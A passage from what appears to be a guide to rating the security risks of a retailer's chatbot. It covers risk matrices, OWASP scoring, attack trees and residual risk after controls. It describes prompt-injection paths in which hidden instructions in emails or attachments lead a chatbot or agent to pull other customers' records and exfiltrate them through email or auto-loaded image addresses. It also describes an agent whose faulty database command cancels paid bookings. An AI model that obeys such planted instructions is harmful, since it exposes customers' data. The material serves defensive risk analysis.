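Ordinary security flaws have continued to affect chatbots in 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes two exposures of stored chatbot conversations, one of them at the US retailer Sears, and traces them to misconfiguration and SQL injection. In July, Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported a critical flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform for building customer service chatbots. An attacker who had compromised one chatbot could secretly read its conversations, impersonate it and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same project. The attacker could then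 have asked customers for passwords or financial details. An analyst should count this as possible harm, not as a breach of every company that used the platform.

Meta's support chatbot is a better 2026 example of actual harm caused by a chatbot's own actions, because it let attackers take over prominent Instagram accounts.

The only cost figure in these accounts is the damages in *Moffatt*. They can support the claim that a thief might take every record a chatbot can reach, but not the guess of 2 euros per customer. The retailer could get a better estimate from its insurer or a company that handles breach notices.

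### Fame, embarrassment and small losses

A vulnerability can get a high impact rating just because it is famous. EchoLeak made headlines, and Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS, but its score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database is 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). The scorers disagreed about whether the flaw could alter data and whether its effects went beyond the vulnerable component. Neither score depends on what a particular company keeps in its files. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and Cybersecurity Dive reported no evidence that anyone had targeted them. The retailer should take EchoLeak seriously because its chatbot has a similar combination of permissions, but it should estimate the loss from its own records.

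Teams also tend to rate embarrassment as severely as data loss. If a customer gets the chatbot to write a rude poem about the retailer, the screenshot may spread widely and the retailer may spend a few days answering journalists, but no customer records have leaked, so there is no breach to report. A leaked system prompt that contains no password is usually only an embarrassment too. If the team rates every embarrassing answer High, the rating no longer distinguishes bad publicity from the theft of 400,000 records.

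Small losses, by contrast, go unrated because each one seems too minor. Air Canada owed one customer about 650 Canadian dollars. If a company with the retailer's 1.2 million conversations a year made a mistake of that size in one of every 10,000 conversations, it would owe 120 customers a total of about 78,000 Canadian dollars. Staff who settle such complaints one at a time may never notice the total, so someone should add up the losses at least once a year.

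## Combining likelihood and impact in a risk matrix

The retailer's analyst has a likelihood and an impact for each of the four scenarios and must combine them into one rating per scenario to rank the scenarios. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a table with likelihood levels on one side, impact levels on the other, and a risk rating in each cell. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices*, published in March 2026, counts matrices among the most widely used risk assessment tools because they are simple and practical. They also have serious mathematical flaws, some of which affect the retailer's ratings.

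### The retailer's matrix

The analyst scores Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, for both likelihood and impact, and multiplies the two scores.

| | Low impact (1) | Moderate impact (2) | High impact (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood (3) | 3, moderate | 6, high | 9, very high |
| Moderate likelihood (2) | 2, low | 4, moderate | 6, high |
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, very low | 2, low | 3, moderate |

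The four scenarios then get these ratings:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record theft | Moderate (2) | High (3) | 6 | High |
| Cost run-up | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 4 | Moderate |
| Refund fraud | High (3) | Low (1) | 3 | Moderate |
| Mistaken refund | High (3) | Low (1) | 3 | Moderate |

Record theft ranks first because the analyst rated its impact for the worst case. For the smaller theft of 20,000 records, it would score 4, the same as a cost run-up. The cost run-up could also reach 6 if nobody noticed it before the monthly invoice. The analyst therefore notes beside each score which case it assumes.

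### What a tie hides

Refund fraud and mistaken refunds both score 3, and each should cost at most about 3,000 euros a year. But fraud could get worse if a wording that tricks the chatbot spreads online, while mistaken refunds could get worse if one outdated rule affects thousands of cases. The score also leaves out customers whose refunds the chatbot wrongly refuses.

A scenario with Low likelihood and High impact would also score 3. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a breach that cost 20 million euros in fines and compensation would tie with refund fraud, although the breach might bankrupt the retailer. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a group that works on particle therapy for cancer, describes the same problem in a method that multiplies three ratings instead of two. Many combinations give the same product,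 and a larger product doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk.

The word "moderate" hides even more than the score does, since it also covers the cost run-up, with an estimated loss of 140,000 euros.

### A published rating, recalculated

Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024) rate the security risks of an imaginary university's chatbot in *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes*. Students and staff sign in to ask about courses and administration. The university has fine-tuned an open model on its own questions and answers and connected it to a knowledge base that includes sensitive data about students and staff. A filter compares each prompt with past injection attacks but misses variations on them, and nobody reviews the logs of the chatbot's answers.

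The study rates two threats to this chatbot, prompt injection and data poisoning. In data poisoning, someone plants harmful examples in a public dataset that the university later uses for training.

Pankajakshan and colleagues rate risks with the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology. The assessor scores from 0 to 9 eight likelihood factors, such as the attackers' motive and how easy the weakness is to exploit, and averages the scores. Impact has four technical factors (confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability) and four business factors (money, reputation, compliance and privacy). An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to just under 6 is Medium, and 6 or above is High. A table then combines likelihood and impact in the same pattern as the retailer's matrix, but its five ratings are called Note, Low, Medium, High and Critical.

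| Step | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood factors | 6, 4, 7, 6, 9, 5, 9, 8 | 6, 4, 0, 9, 3, 3, 1, 8 |
| Likelihood | 54 ÷ 8 = 6.75, High | 34 ÷ 8 = 4.25, Medium |
| Technical impact | (5 + 0 + 0 + 7) ÷ 4 = 3 | (0 + 7 + 0 + 9) ÷ 4 = 4 |
| Business impact | (7 + 5 + 5 + 7) ÷ 4 = 6 | (7 + 9 + 5 + 7) ÷ 4 = 7 |
| Average of the two impacts | 4.5, Medium | 5.5, Medium |
| Published rating | High | Medium |
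| Business impact alone | 6, High | 7, High |
| Rating with business impact alone | Critical | High |

The arithmetic in the study is correct, but averaging the technical and business impacts departs from OWASP's instructions. OWASP tells assessors to use the business impact if they have good information about it, and the technical impact otherwise. Using the business impact alone moves both threats up a level. Prompt injection, with High likelihood and High impact, becomes Critical, and data poisoning, with Medium likelihood and High impact, becomes High.

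The order stays the same, so a university choosing what to fix first would choose the same risk. If it had decided to launch only when no risk was Critical, though, it could launch under the published ratings but not under the recalculated ones. The Critical rating is fragile because a business impact of 6 only just counts as High. One point less on any of the four factors would lower the average to 5.75 and return the overall rating to High.

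The university is imaginary, so it arguably has no good business information. In that case, the rule is to use technical impact alone, which gives High for prompt injection and Medium for data poisoning, the same as the published ratings.

The choice of rule matters more in OWASP's worked example, which has a Medium likelihood, a technical impact of 7.25 and a business impact of 2.25. The overall rating is High if the assessor uses the technical impact, Low if they use the business impact, and Medium if they average the two to get 4.75.

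Pankajakshan and colleagues also describe the confidentiality loss from prompt injection in two ways. In their table of reasons, they call the disclosed data minimal and non-sensitive, but in their table of scores, they call it extensive and critical and score the loss as 5. OWASP's standard scores are 2 for the first description and 7 for the second, though organisations may set their own.

A score of 2 would make the technical impact 2.25 (Low), and a 7 would make it 3.5 (Medium). Averaging either figure with the business impact still gives Medium (4.125 or 4.75), so the published rating doesn't change. But a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether an attacker would get trivial data or students' private records.

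Averaging the likelihood factors can also produce odd results. If an attack scores 1 for ease of exploit, which means it is only theoretical, and 9 for every other factor, its average is 8 and its likelihood is High. A theoretical attack probably shouldn't get that rating.

OWASP opens its page with a disclaimer about the long debate over how to weight attackers' skill, and refers readers to more established methods, including NIST's guide. It also suggests adjusting the scores until the results match a team of experts' ratings. This may make the ratings easier to accept, but a match produced this way isn't evidence that the method is accurate.

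### Cox's criticisms

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) made four criticisms that later writers still discuss. The first is poor resolution, meaning that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly selected pairs of hazards, and can give very different risks the same rating. The percentage applies to random pairs, so a company's own list of hazards could be easier or harder to sort.

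The second criticism is that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. This can happen with the retailer's own bands. Suppose two faults could each disrupt the retailer's annual sale, so each can happen at most once a year.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the year | 12% | 90% |
| Loss if it happens | 510,000 euros | 490,000 euros |
| Likelihood | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) |
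| Impact | High (3) | Moderate (2) |
| Score | 6 | 4 |
| Chance × loss | 61,200 euros | 441,000 euros |

Fault A gets a higher score than fault B, although B's expected loss (the chance multiplied by the loss) is about seven times as large. The two losses are almost the same, but only A's is above the 500,000-euro limit. B's chance is much higher than A's, yet both count as Moderate because even a 90 per cent chance means less than one case a year on average.

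Moving that limit would fix this pair and create the same problem elsewhere. For example, each of these risks has an expected loss of 60,000 euros:

- A 5 per cent chance of losing 1.2 million euros scores 3.
- A 20 per cent chance of losing 300,000 euros scores 4.
- A 10 per cent chance of losing 600,000 euros scores 6.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining the proof, gives a geometric reason. On a chart with impact along the bottom and likelihood up the side, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through some of them. A matrix can therefore put risks with different expected losses in the same cell and risks with equal expected losses in different cells.

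Cox therefore asked what a matrix could still get right, and set three conditions for one with green, yellow and red cells:

1. Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. A small rise in likelihood and impact never moves a risk from green straight to red.
3. Equal risks get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three conditions. The low-likelihood row and the low-impact column are green, the cell for high likelihood and high impact is red, and the other three cells are yellow. At the retailer, refund fraud and mistaken refunds would be green, while record theft and the cost run-up would be yellow. The refunds and the cost run-up, rated moderate in the retailer's matrix, would no longer share a rating, but record theft and the cost run-up would now tie for the highest.

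The arrangement also assumes that each scale has a maximum. The retailer's High impact band has no maximum, so the 5 per cent chance of losing 20 million euros would be green. The retailer shouldn't adopt the colours until it has decided how to handle very large losses.

Errors are most common when frequent events tend to be minor and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix for hazards whose frequency and severity always add up to a constant. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium because its severity is high, and the product of the two is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, though its product is 0.14. With these numbers, every medium hazard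 has a smaller product than every low one, so ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

The retailer's scenarios have a similar pattern, with frequent, cheap refunds and rare, expensive thefts. This is a reason not to rely on the scores alone, though it doesn't prove that the scenarios are ranked wrongly.

The third criticism is that the ratings are a poor basis for spending money. If the retailer could afford to fix only one of the two faults and went by the scores, it would fix fault A and leave the one with the larger expected loss. OWASP advises fixing the most severe risks first and says that fixing less important ones doesn't help, even if it can be done cheaply. That advice depends on the ranking being right, and it doesn't account for how many small fixes the same budget could buy.

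The fourth criticism is that both the inputs and the results depend on subjective judgement, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Cox concludes that people can still use matrices, but should do so with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

### Later replies

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the second criticism on real data for twelve infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the pattern that should cause the most ranking errors. Even so, the matrix never rated one of these infections above another that posed a greater risk. Its resolution was poor, however, because the low rating covered a thousandfold range of risk.

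They could produce a reversal only by inventing further hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. This is only mild reassurance, because there were just twelve infections and the severity figures were judgements rounded to powers of ten.

Other writers are more critical of risk matrices. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study of the oil and gas industry by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel, who found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. They also showed that a ranking can depend on arbitrary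 choices, such as whether 1 stands for the lowest level or the highest. Of the 30 papers they examined, five used 1 for the highest.

The retailer's ranking has this weakness because its scores are ordinal. They give an order but no distances, so the analyst could equally have used 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The analyst could also have counted downwards, with 1 for High and 3 for Low, so that the smallest product would be the worst risk.

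| Scenario | Scores of 1, 2, 3 | Scores of 1, 2, 5 | Counting down (smallest is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record theft | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Cost run-up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refund fraud | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistaken refund | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Record theft ranks first in all three columns. The cost run-up scores 4 in each, but ranks second in one and last in the other two. The retailer's matrix gives 3 and 4 the same rating, which is sensible because the difference between them comes from the choice of numbers. If the analyst wants to rank the cost run-up above the refunds, they should do so because its estimated loss is much larger.

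Multiplying the scores causes the problem in this table, and a matrix doesn't require it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which uses rainfall in Sydney as an example, sets out a consistent way to issue and evaluate warnings from a matrix. Multiplying certainty by severity is inconsistent with that method, and the paper calls this the essence of Cox's criticism. The retailer could likewise drop the scores and choose each cell's rating directly. It would then have to justify each rating, for instance by explaining why a rare disaster should rank with a frequent nuisance.

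### Using a matrix with fewer mistakes

Risk matrices have practical advantages despite the mathematical criticisms. A team can place a dozen scenarios in an afternoon. Matrices also give people from different departments a common way to discuss risk, so a refunds manager who has never read a security paper can still object that fraud belongs in a different row. If the analyst records the reasons for each placement, anyone can check them later.

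A matrix doesn't supply those reasons by itself. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, says matrices add structure, consistency and transparency, but notes that they show others what the assessor did, not necessarily why. It also says a matrix is useful only if its results have a clear meaning, preferably a quantitative one.

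The most important repair is therefore to define the bands in units. The retailer has done this with euros and cases a year, and it should print these definitions on the matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested different designs in two online experiments with 2,699 people, using imaginary flood risks. Matrices were generally only slightly easier to understand than plain text. Labels that multiplied at each step, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people compare risks better than labels from 1 to 5 did. The evidence for putting the details on the axes instead of in a separate key was weaker.

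The participants were mostly unfamiliar with matrices and compared only one or two risks at a time, so the results may not apply to security teams. The experiments also measured understanding, so they don't show whether a better design leads to better decisions.

Very large losses need separate treatment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to cover the full range of possible outcomes, typically in three to eight bands. The retailer's top band technically meets this requirement, but it groups a loss of 600,000 euros with one of 20 million euros. The retailer could add a fourth band, but it would be simpler to tell whoever decides on the launch about any loss that could close the company, whatever its score.

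The analyst should also keep both ratings visible. "Moderate likelihood, High impact" is more useful to a manager than "6" because it suggests whether to work on preventing the event or limiting the damage. Harm to customers also needs its own line. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss only if they can be expressed in common terms, and few people would accept putting a value in euros on a customer's physical safety.

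When two scenarios tie, someone has to decide which comes first and give reasons. Of the two refund scenarios, the analyst puts mistaken refunds first because checking the chatbot's instructions against the current returns policy takes little work and would also help customers whose refunds the chatbot wrongly refuses. The refunds manager may disagree, perhaps because a fraud method is already spreading online, which would be a good reason to change the order.

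Finally, adding or averaging scores is misleading. Refund fraud and mistaken refunds add up to 6, the same as record theft, but together they cost at most about 6,000 euros a year, while the worst case for record theft is 900,000 euros. The four scenarios have an average score of 4, and adding two trivial scenarios that score 1 each would lower it to 3 without making the chatbot any safer.

### The risk register

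A risk register is the list where a company keeps its risks, their ratings and what it has decided to do about them. Each entry should give enough detail for someone who missed the meeting to challenge the rating or act on it. An entry for record theft might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and date | Record theft, October 2026 |
| Scenario | An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the chatbot sends them other customers' records |
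| Likelihood | Moderate: 0.13 to 0.45 thefts expected in the next twelve months |
| Reason for likelihood | A serious campaign would probably succeed, but such campaigns seem rare |
| Impact on the retailer | High: 900,000 euros if the thief takes every record, 140,000 if staff stop the theft at 20,000 |
| Harm to others | Customers risk fraud, unwanted contact or physical danger |
| Risk rating | High (Moderate likelihood, High impact) |
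| Main assumptions | One serious campaign every two to three years; no limit on record look-ups |
| What would change the rating | Two serious campaigns a year, or access to the current customer's record only |
| Existing controls | None confirmed by a test |
| Owner | The head of customer support, by name |
| Decision and deadline | Restrict record look-ups before launch, or have the managing director accept the risk in writing |
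| Rating after controls | Blank until someone has tested the restriction |
| Next review | After any change to the model, tools or permissions, and within twelve months |

The owner should be one person with the authority to restrict the look-ups or pay for the work. If the owner is a whole department, the deadline can easily pass before anyone starts.

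## Tracing attack paths and rating again after controls

The retailer's register lists record theft as a single event. To choose a control, the analyst needs to know which steps the theft involves and how many ways a thief could carry out each one. An attack tree shows this in a diagram, with the attacker's goal at the top and each level below breaking it into smaller steps.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Eavesdropping on the combination, though, requires the owner to say it aloud and the thief to be listening. A tree therefore contains both alternatives, where one success is enough, and required steps, which must all succeed.

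The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value, such as its cost, and works upwards. The attacker takes the cheapest of any alternatives, and the analyst adds up the costs of required steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Blocking that route helps only until the attacker turns to the next cheapest. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the thief can switch to threats, and the cheapest attack then costs $60,000.

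### How MATRA turns a tree into a rating

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) apply attack trees to language models that use tools. They start from a harm, such as the theft of customer data, and split it into objectives that must all succeed. Under each objective they list attack vectors, the concrete ways to achieve it in that system. Hidden instructions in a support email would be one vector, and hidden instructions in a web page another.

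Each vector gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the attack takes, so it is High when the attacker is easily good enough. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the attack works despite the existing controls. A table combines them:

| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
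| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective, since an attacker will choose the easiest vector, and then the lowest of these across objectives, since the attack fails if any objective fails. The analyst then combines this likelihood for the whole scenario with the scenario's impact in a matrix identical to the retailer's, with scores from 1 to 9.

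### The OpenClaw assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term notes. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and gives the assistant instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The assistant also answers customers' emails and has full access to the platform's database. They derive nine scenarios:

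| Asset | What goes wrong | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Someone steals the keys to other services | High |
| Messaging accounts | The assistant sends unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Long-term memory | Someone plants false notes | Moderate |
| Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Database | Someone steals customer data and booking records | High |
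| The assistant itself | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
| Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| Customers | The assistant's messages trick them into giving up passwords | High |

The four threat sources are a malicious customer with little technical skill, a moderately skilled competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Van hamme and colleagues work out risk scores for three of the scenarios, all with High impact:

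| Scenario and source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by a customer | None | High | 9, very high |
| Data theft by a customer | Network sandbox | High | 9, very high |
| Data theft by a customer | Sandbox, outbound allow-list and output cleaning | Low | 3, moderate |
| Disruption by a competitor | None | High | 9, very high |
| Disruption by a competitor | Limits on database queries | Low | 3, moderate |
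| Accidental record corruption | None | Moderate | 6, high |
| Accidental record corruption | Read-only database role | Low | 3, moderate |

To steal data, the customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in the attachment. The assistant follows the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. It can send the records by running a command that contacts a web server, by writing an email or, as in EchoLeak, by putting the data into the address of an image, which Telegram loads automatically.

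The sandbox cuts off internet access for the commands, but the email tool runs outside it and Telegram still loads images, so the likelihood of getting the data out stays High. An allow-list restricts who can receive email from the assistant, and output cleaning removes suspicious web addresses from its replies. Together with the sandbox, these controls lower that likelihood to Low. The likelihood of manipulating the assistant remains High because it still has to read customers' emails.

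The final score of 3 may be too low. An assistant that answers support email has to be able to write to customers, and the thief in this scenario is a customer. If the allow-list includes every customer, the assistant could still email the stolen data to the thief. Van hamme and colleagues also note that the browser runs outside the sandbox. If the thief could make the assistant open a web address containing stolen data, neither added control would stop it. Under the combination table, a vector with a Low chance of success gets a Low likelihood only if capability fit is Moderate or Low. If getting the data out takes no more skill than this customer has, the fit is High, the likelihood is Moderate and the score is 6.

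The assistant can corrupt data accidentally, without an attacker. The developer asks it to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, and the payment software starts issuing refunds. A read-only role prevents this, but it also prevents the assistant from cancelling any bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before the database saves it.

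The scores for this accident may be too high. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as Moderate in their impact table, but they give each scenario the highest impact rating from any source, which here comes from deliberate attacks. With Moderate impact, the read-only role would lower the score from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3, and the accident would rank lower among the developer's problems.

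### Two errors in opposite directions

Taking the highest likelihood among alternative routes ignores how many routes there are, and taking the lowest among required steps ignores how hard it is to succeed at all of them. For example, a theft might have two required steps, where each route to either step has a 20 per cent chance of working.

| Routes to each step | Chance by the rule | Chance if all routes are independent |
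|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Five | 20% | 67% × 67% = 45% |

The rule gives 20 per cent in both rows, although the second theft is about eleven times as likely as the first. That figure is five times the chance that both steps succeed when each has only one route. If a step has five independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent, so 20 per cent is far too low for that step.

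The routes may not be independent. If one weakness opens all five, they succeed or fail together and 20 per cent is right for each step. If an assistant that obeys a thief always goes on to send the data, the chance of both is the chance that it obeys. The chance that at least one alternative succeeds is never below that of the most likely one, and the chance that all required steps succeed is never above that of the least likely one. The analyst therefore can't assume that any error in the combined result overstates the risk.

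Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend also looking at the full attack surface (all the feasible vectors together), but give no formula for doing so. A simple remedy is to write the number of open routes beside each step. Closing four of five routes would then show as progress, even though the rating stays the same.

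### Two healthcare studies

Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi published two analyses of a healthcare assistant in 2026. In each, they build attack trees for three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and cutting off access to them.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* uses scales from 1 to 5 and gives detailed scores only for interference with procedures:

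| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Mixing up two patients' information | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The study's most useful addition is an impact scale defined by clinical harm to patients, from none to life-threatening. Its likelihood scale is weaker because, like the New Zealand government's, it can rate an attack "almost certain" just because it is easy.

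In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack-defence trees, which also show the controls attached to the steps they make harder. They replace the likelihood scale with the exploitability part of CVSS:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is a standard number for one question, such as whether the attacker can work over the internet or needs an administrator's account. As in MATRA, the highest value counts among alternatives and the lowest among required steps. To inject a prompt, for example, an attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, for which the tree gives five routes, and then has to write instructions that work. Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate how different controls would change the score:

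| Controls | Getting control of the prompt | Making the injection work | Whole path | CVSS score with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Guard the prompt only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

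Adding human approval gives no improvement over hardening the five routes alone. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid duplicating protection, though they still value approval as a fail-safe. Approval is redundant only if the 1.62 estimate for hardening is accurate, and a second barrier is most useful when the estimate for the first is wrong.

The scores barely distinguish the risks before treatment, since 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that the trees still show where each path is weak, and that the change in score after a control matters more than the starting score.

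One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules can lower a path's score when the system has more weaknesses. They set the complexity of the injection step by a majority vote among the routes that lead to it, and count a tie as high complexity. With a single easy route that has an exploitability of 3.89, the path scores 7.5. If the system also has a difficult route, the vote is tied, so the injection counts as high complexity and the score falls to 5.9. They call this treatment of ties conservative, but here it understates the risk, because the attacker can still use the easy route.

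Neither study reports attacking a working system or asking outside experts to check its ratings. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* leaves expert review to future work. The attack-defence study takes exploitability values from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step and assumes how much each control changes those values. For instance, it assumes that rephrasing a prompt raises attack complexity from low to high, although the adaptive attacks described earlier broke similar defences. MATRA's ratings also come from expert judgement. All three are better evidence of how to organise an analysis than of how well any control works.

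### A tree for record theft

The theft of the retailer's customer records has three required steps:

| Required step | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| The chatbot obeys the thief's instructions | Instructions in an email, in an attachment, or in an email with a forged customer address |
| The chatbot looks up other customers' records | The record look-up tool |
| The data reaches the thief | An email to any address, or an image address if the chat window loads images |

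The earlier likelihood rating was based on the assumption that 1 per cent of malicious emails would extract a record. Suppose the test behind that figure used 1,000 emails, and its logs show that the chatbot obeyed 20 of them, looked up another customer's record in 15 of those cases, and sent the record out in 10. The three steps then have success rates of 2, 75 and 67 per cent, which multiply to 1 per cent. The rates can be multiplied even though the steps depend on each other, because each rate is calculated only from the emails that got through the previous step.

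These numbers show that the retailer relies almost entirely on the model's refusal to obey the attack emails. When the model does obey, half of the attempts end in theft, because the look-up and email tools do little to stop them. A tester should therefore follow each attack to the end, since counting every obeyed email as a theft would have doubled the measured rate. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems in which several models work together, likewise advises evaluators to verify the downstream consequence before rating a risk.

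### Controls on injection and on its effects

Some controls make the chatbot less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. The retailer could filter incoming email, mark outside text as untrusted or rent a model that resists injection better. Other controls limit what the chatbot can do if it follows those instructions anyway. The retailer could narrow the chatbot's access to records, restrict whom it can email or require a person's approval. Van hamme and colleagues prefer this second kind, because current defences can make injection less likely but can't rule it out.

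The retailer's numbers support that preference. If a filter halved the share of emails that the chatbot obeys, 0.5 per cent of malicious emails would extract a record instead of 1 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. With one campaign every two to three years, there would be 0.13 to 0.2 thefts a year, which is still Moderate. With a campaign every two years, the success rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent per email for a Low rating.

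The table rates record theft again with one set of controls at a time:

| Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | High | 6, high |
| A filter that halves the share of obeyed emails | Moderate | High | 6, high |
| Email only to registered customers, and no automatic images | Moderate | High | 6, high |
| A cap of 5,000 look-ups a day, and staff who stop a theft within four days | Moderate | Moderate | 4, moderate |
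| Look-ups limited to the signed-in customer's record | Moderate | Low | 2, low |

Restricting email to registered customers achieves little because a thief can open an account. The cap works better, since it limits a four-day theft to 20,000 records, the smaller of the two thefts in the register. The limit on look-ups is best because each successful attack could expose only one customer's record. The scenario still remains in the register, with the harm to that customer noted beside the rating.

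Limiting look-ups also stops a customer from getting a neighbour's record by asking for it, and keeps the chatbot from opening the wrong record when two customers have the same name. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint, such as this limit, often reduces risk in several scenarios, so its effect on one scenario understates its value.

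### What would justify a lower rating

A developer's statement that a control is in place isn't enough to lower a rating. The evidence the analyst needs depends on the control:

| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming email | Attacks written to get past this particular filter |
| Limit on email recipients | Failed attempts to send data to other addresses through every outgoing channel, including images |
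| Cap on look-ups | An unannounced test that reaches the cap, with a record of how long staff take to respond |
| Limit on look-ups | Failed requests for other customers' records, made directly through the service account |
| Approval by a person | The share of planted bad requests that the approver catches |

The filter takes the most testing. To have reasonable confidence that the attack success rate is below 0.2 per cent, the retailer would need about 1,500 test emails without a single theft, since a true rate of 0.2 per cent would produce that result only about 5 per cent of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. The limit on look-ups is much easier to test because it doesn't involve the model. If the database refuses every request for another customer's record, it doesn't matter how persuasive the thief's email is. The analyst should test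 the limit on every route to the database, since a second account with wider access would make the limit useless.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) recommends separating likelihood, impact, active controls and residual exposure, because people often merge them. The retailer can do this by leaving the original ratings in the register and adding the new ones beside them, with the name of the control and the date of the test. If someone later switches off the control to fix a problem with deliveries, the analyst can see which rating applies again.

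### When to repeat the analysis

An older NIST control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-04 Risk Assessment Update*, calls for organisations to update a risk assessment at a set interval and whenever the system changes significantly, and to define in advance what counts as significant. For a chatbot, the definition should include new tools, models and data sources, and any security incident.

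A new tool can add a route to an existing step. For example, if the retailer let the chatbot fill in forms on a courier's website, a thief might be able to extract data through them. The analyst would add this route to the tree, rate it and recalculate the ratings above it. Branches that the tool doesn't affect can keep their ratings.

A new model requires new attack tests, even if it scores better overall. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested the same data analysis agent with four different models. Each model resisted some kinds of attack, but none blocked them all. One technique succeeded in 32 per cent of tests with GPT-5.2, a different one in 44 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another in 56 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. If the retailer changed models but kept the same permissions, it could keep its impact ratings but would need to measure attack success rates again.

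*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* suggests updating likelihoods from incidents and attack tests with a beta-binomial calculation, which in its simplest form pools the old and new counts. If 10 of 1,000 emails succeeded in the old test and 15 of 500 in a new one, the pooled rate is 25 in 1,500, or about 1.7 per cent. Pooling is sensible if the system hasn't changed, but if the provider replaced the model between the tests, the new rate of 3 per cent is the better estimate.

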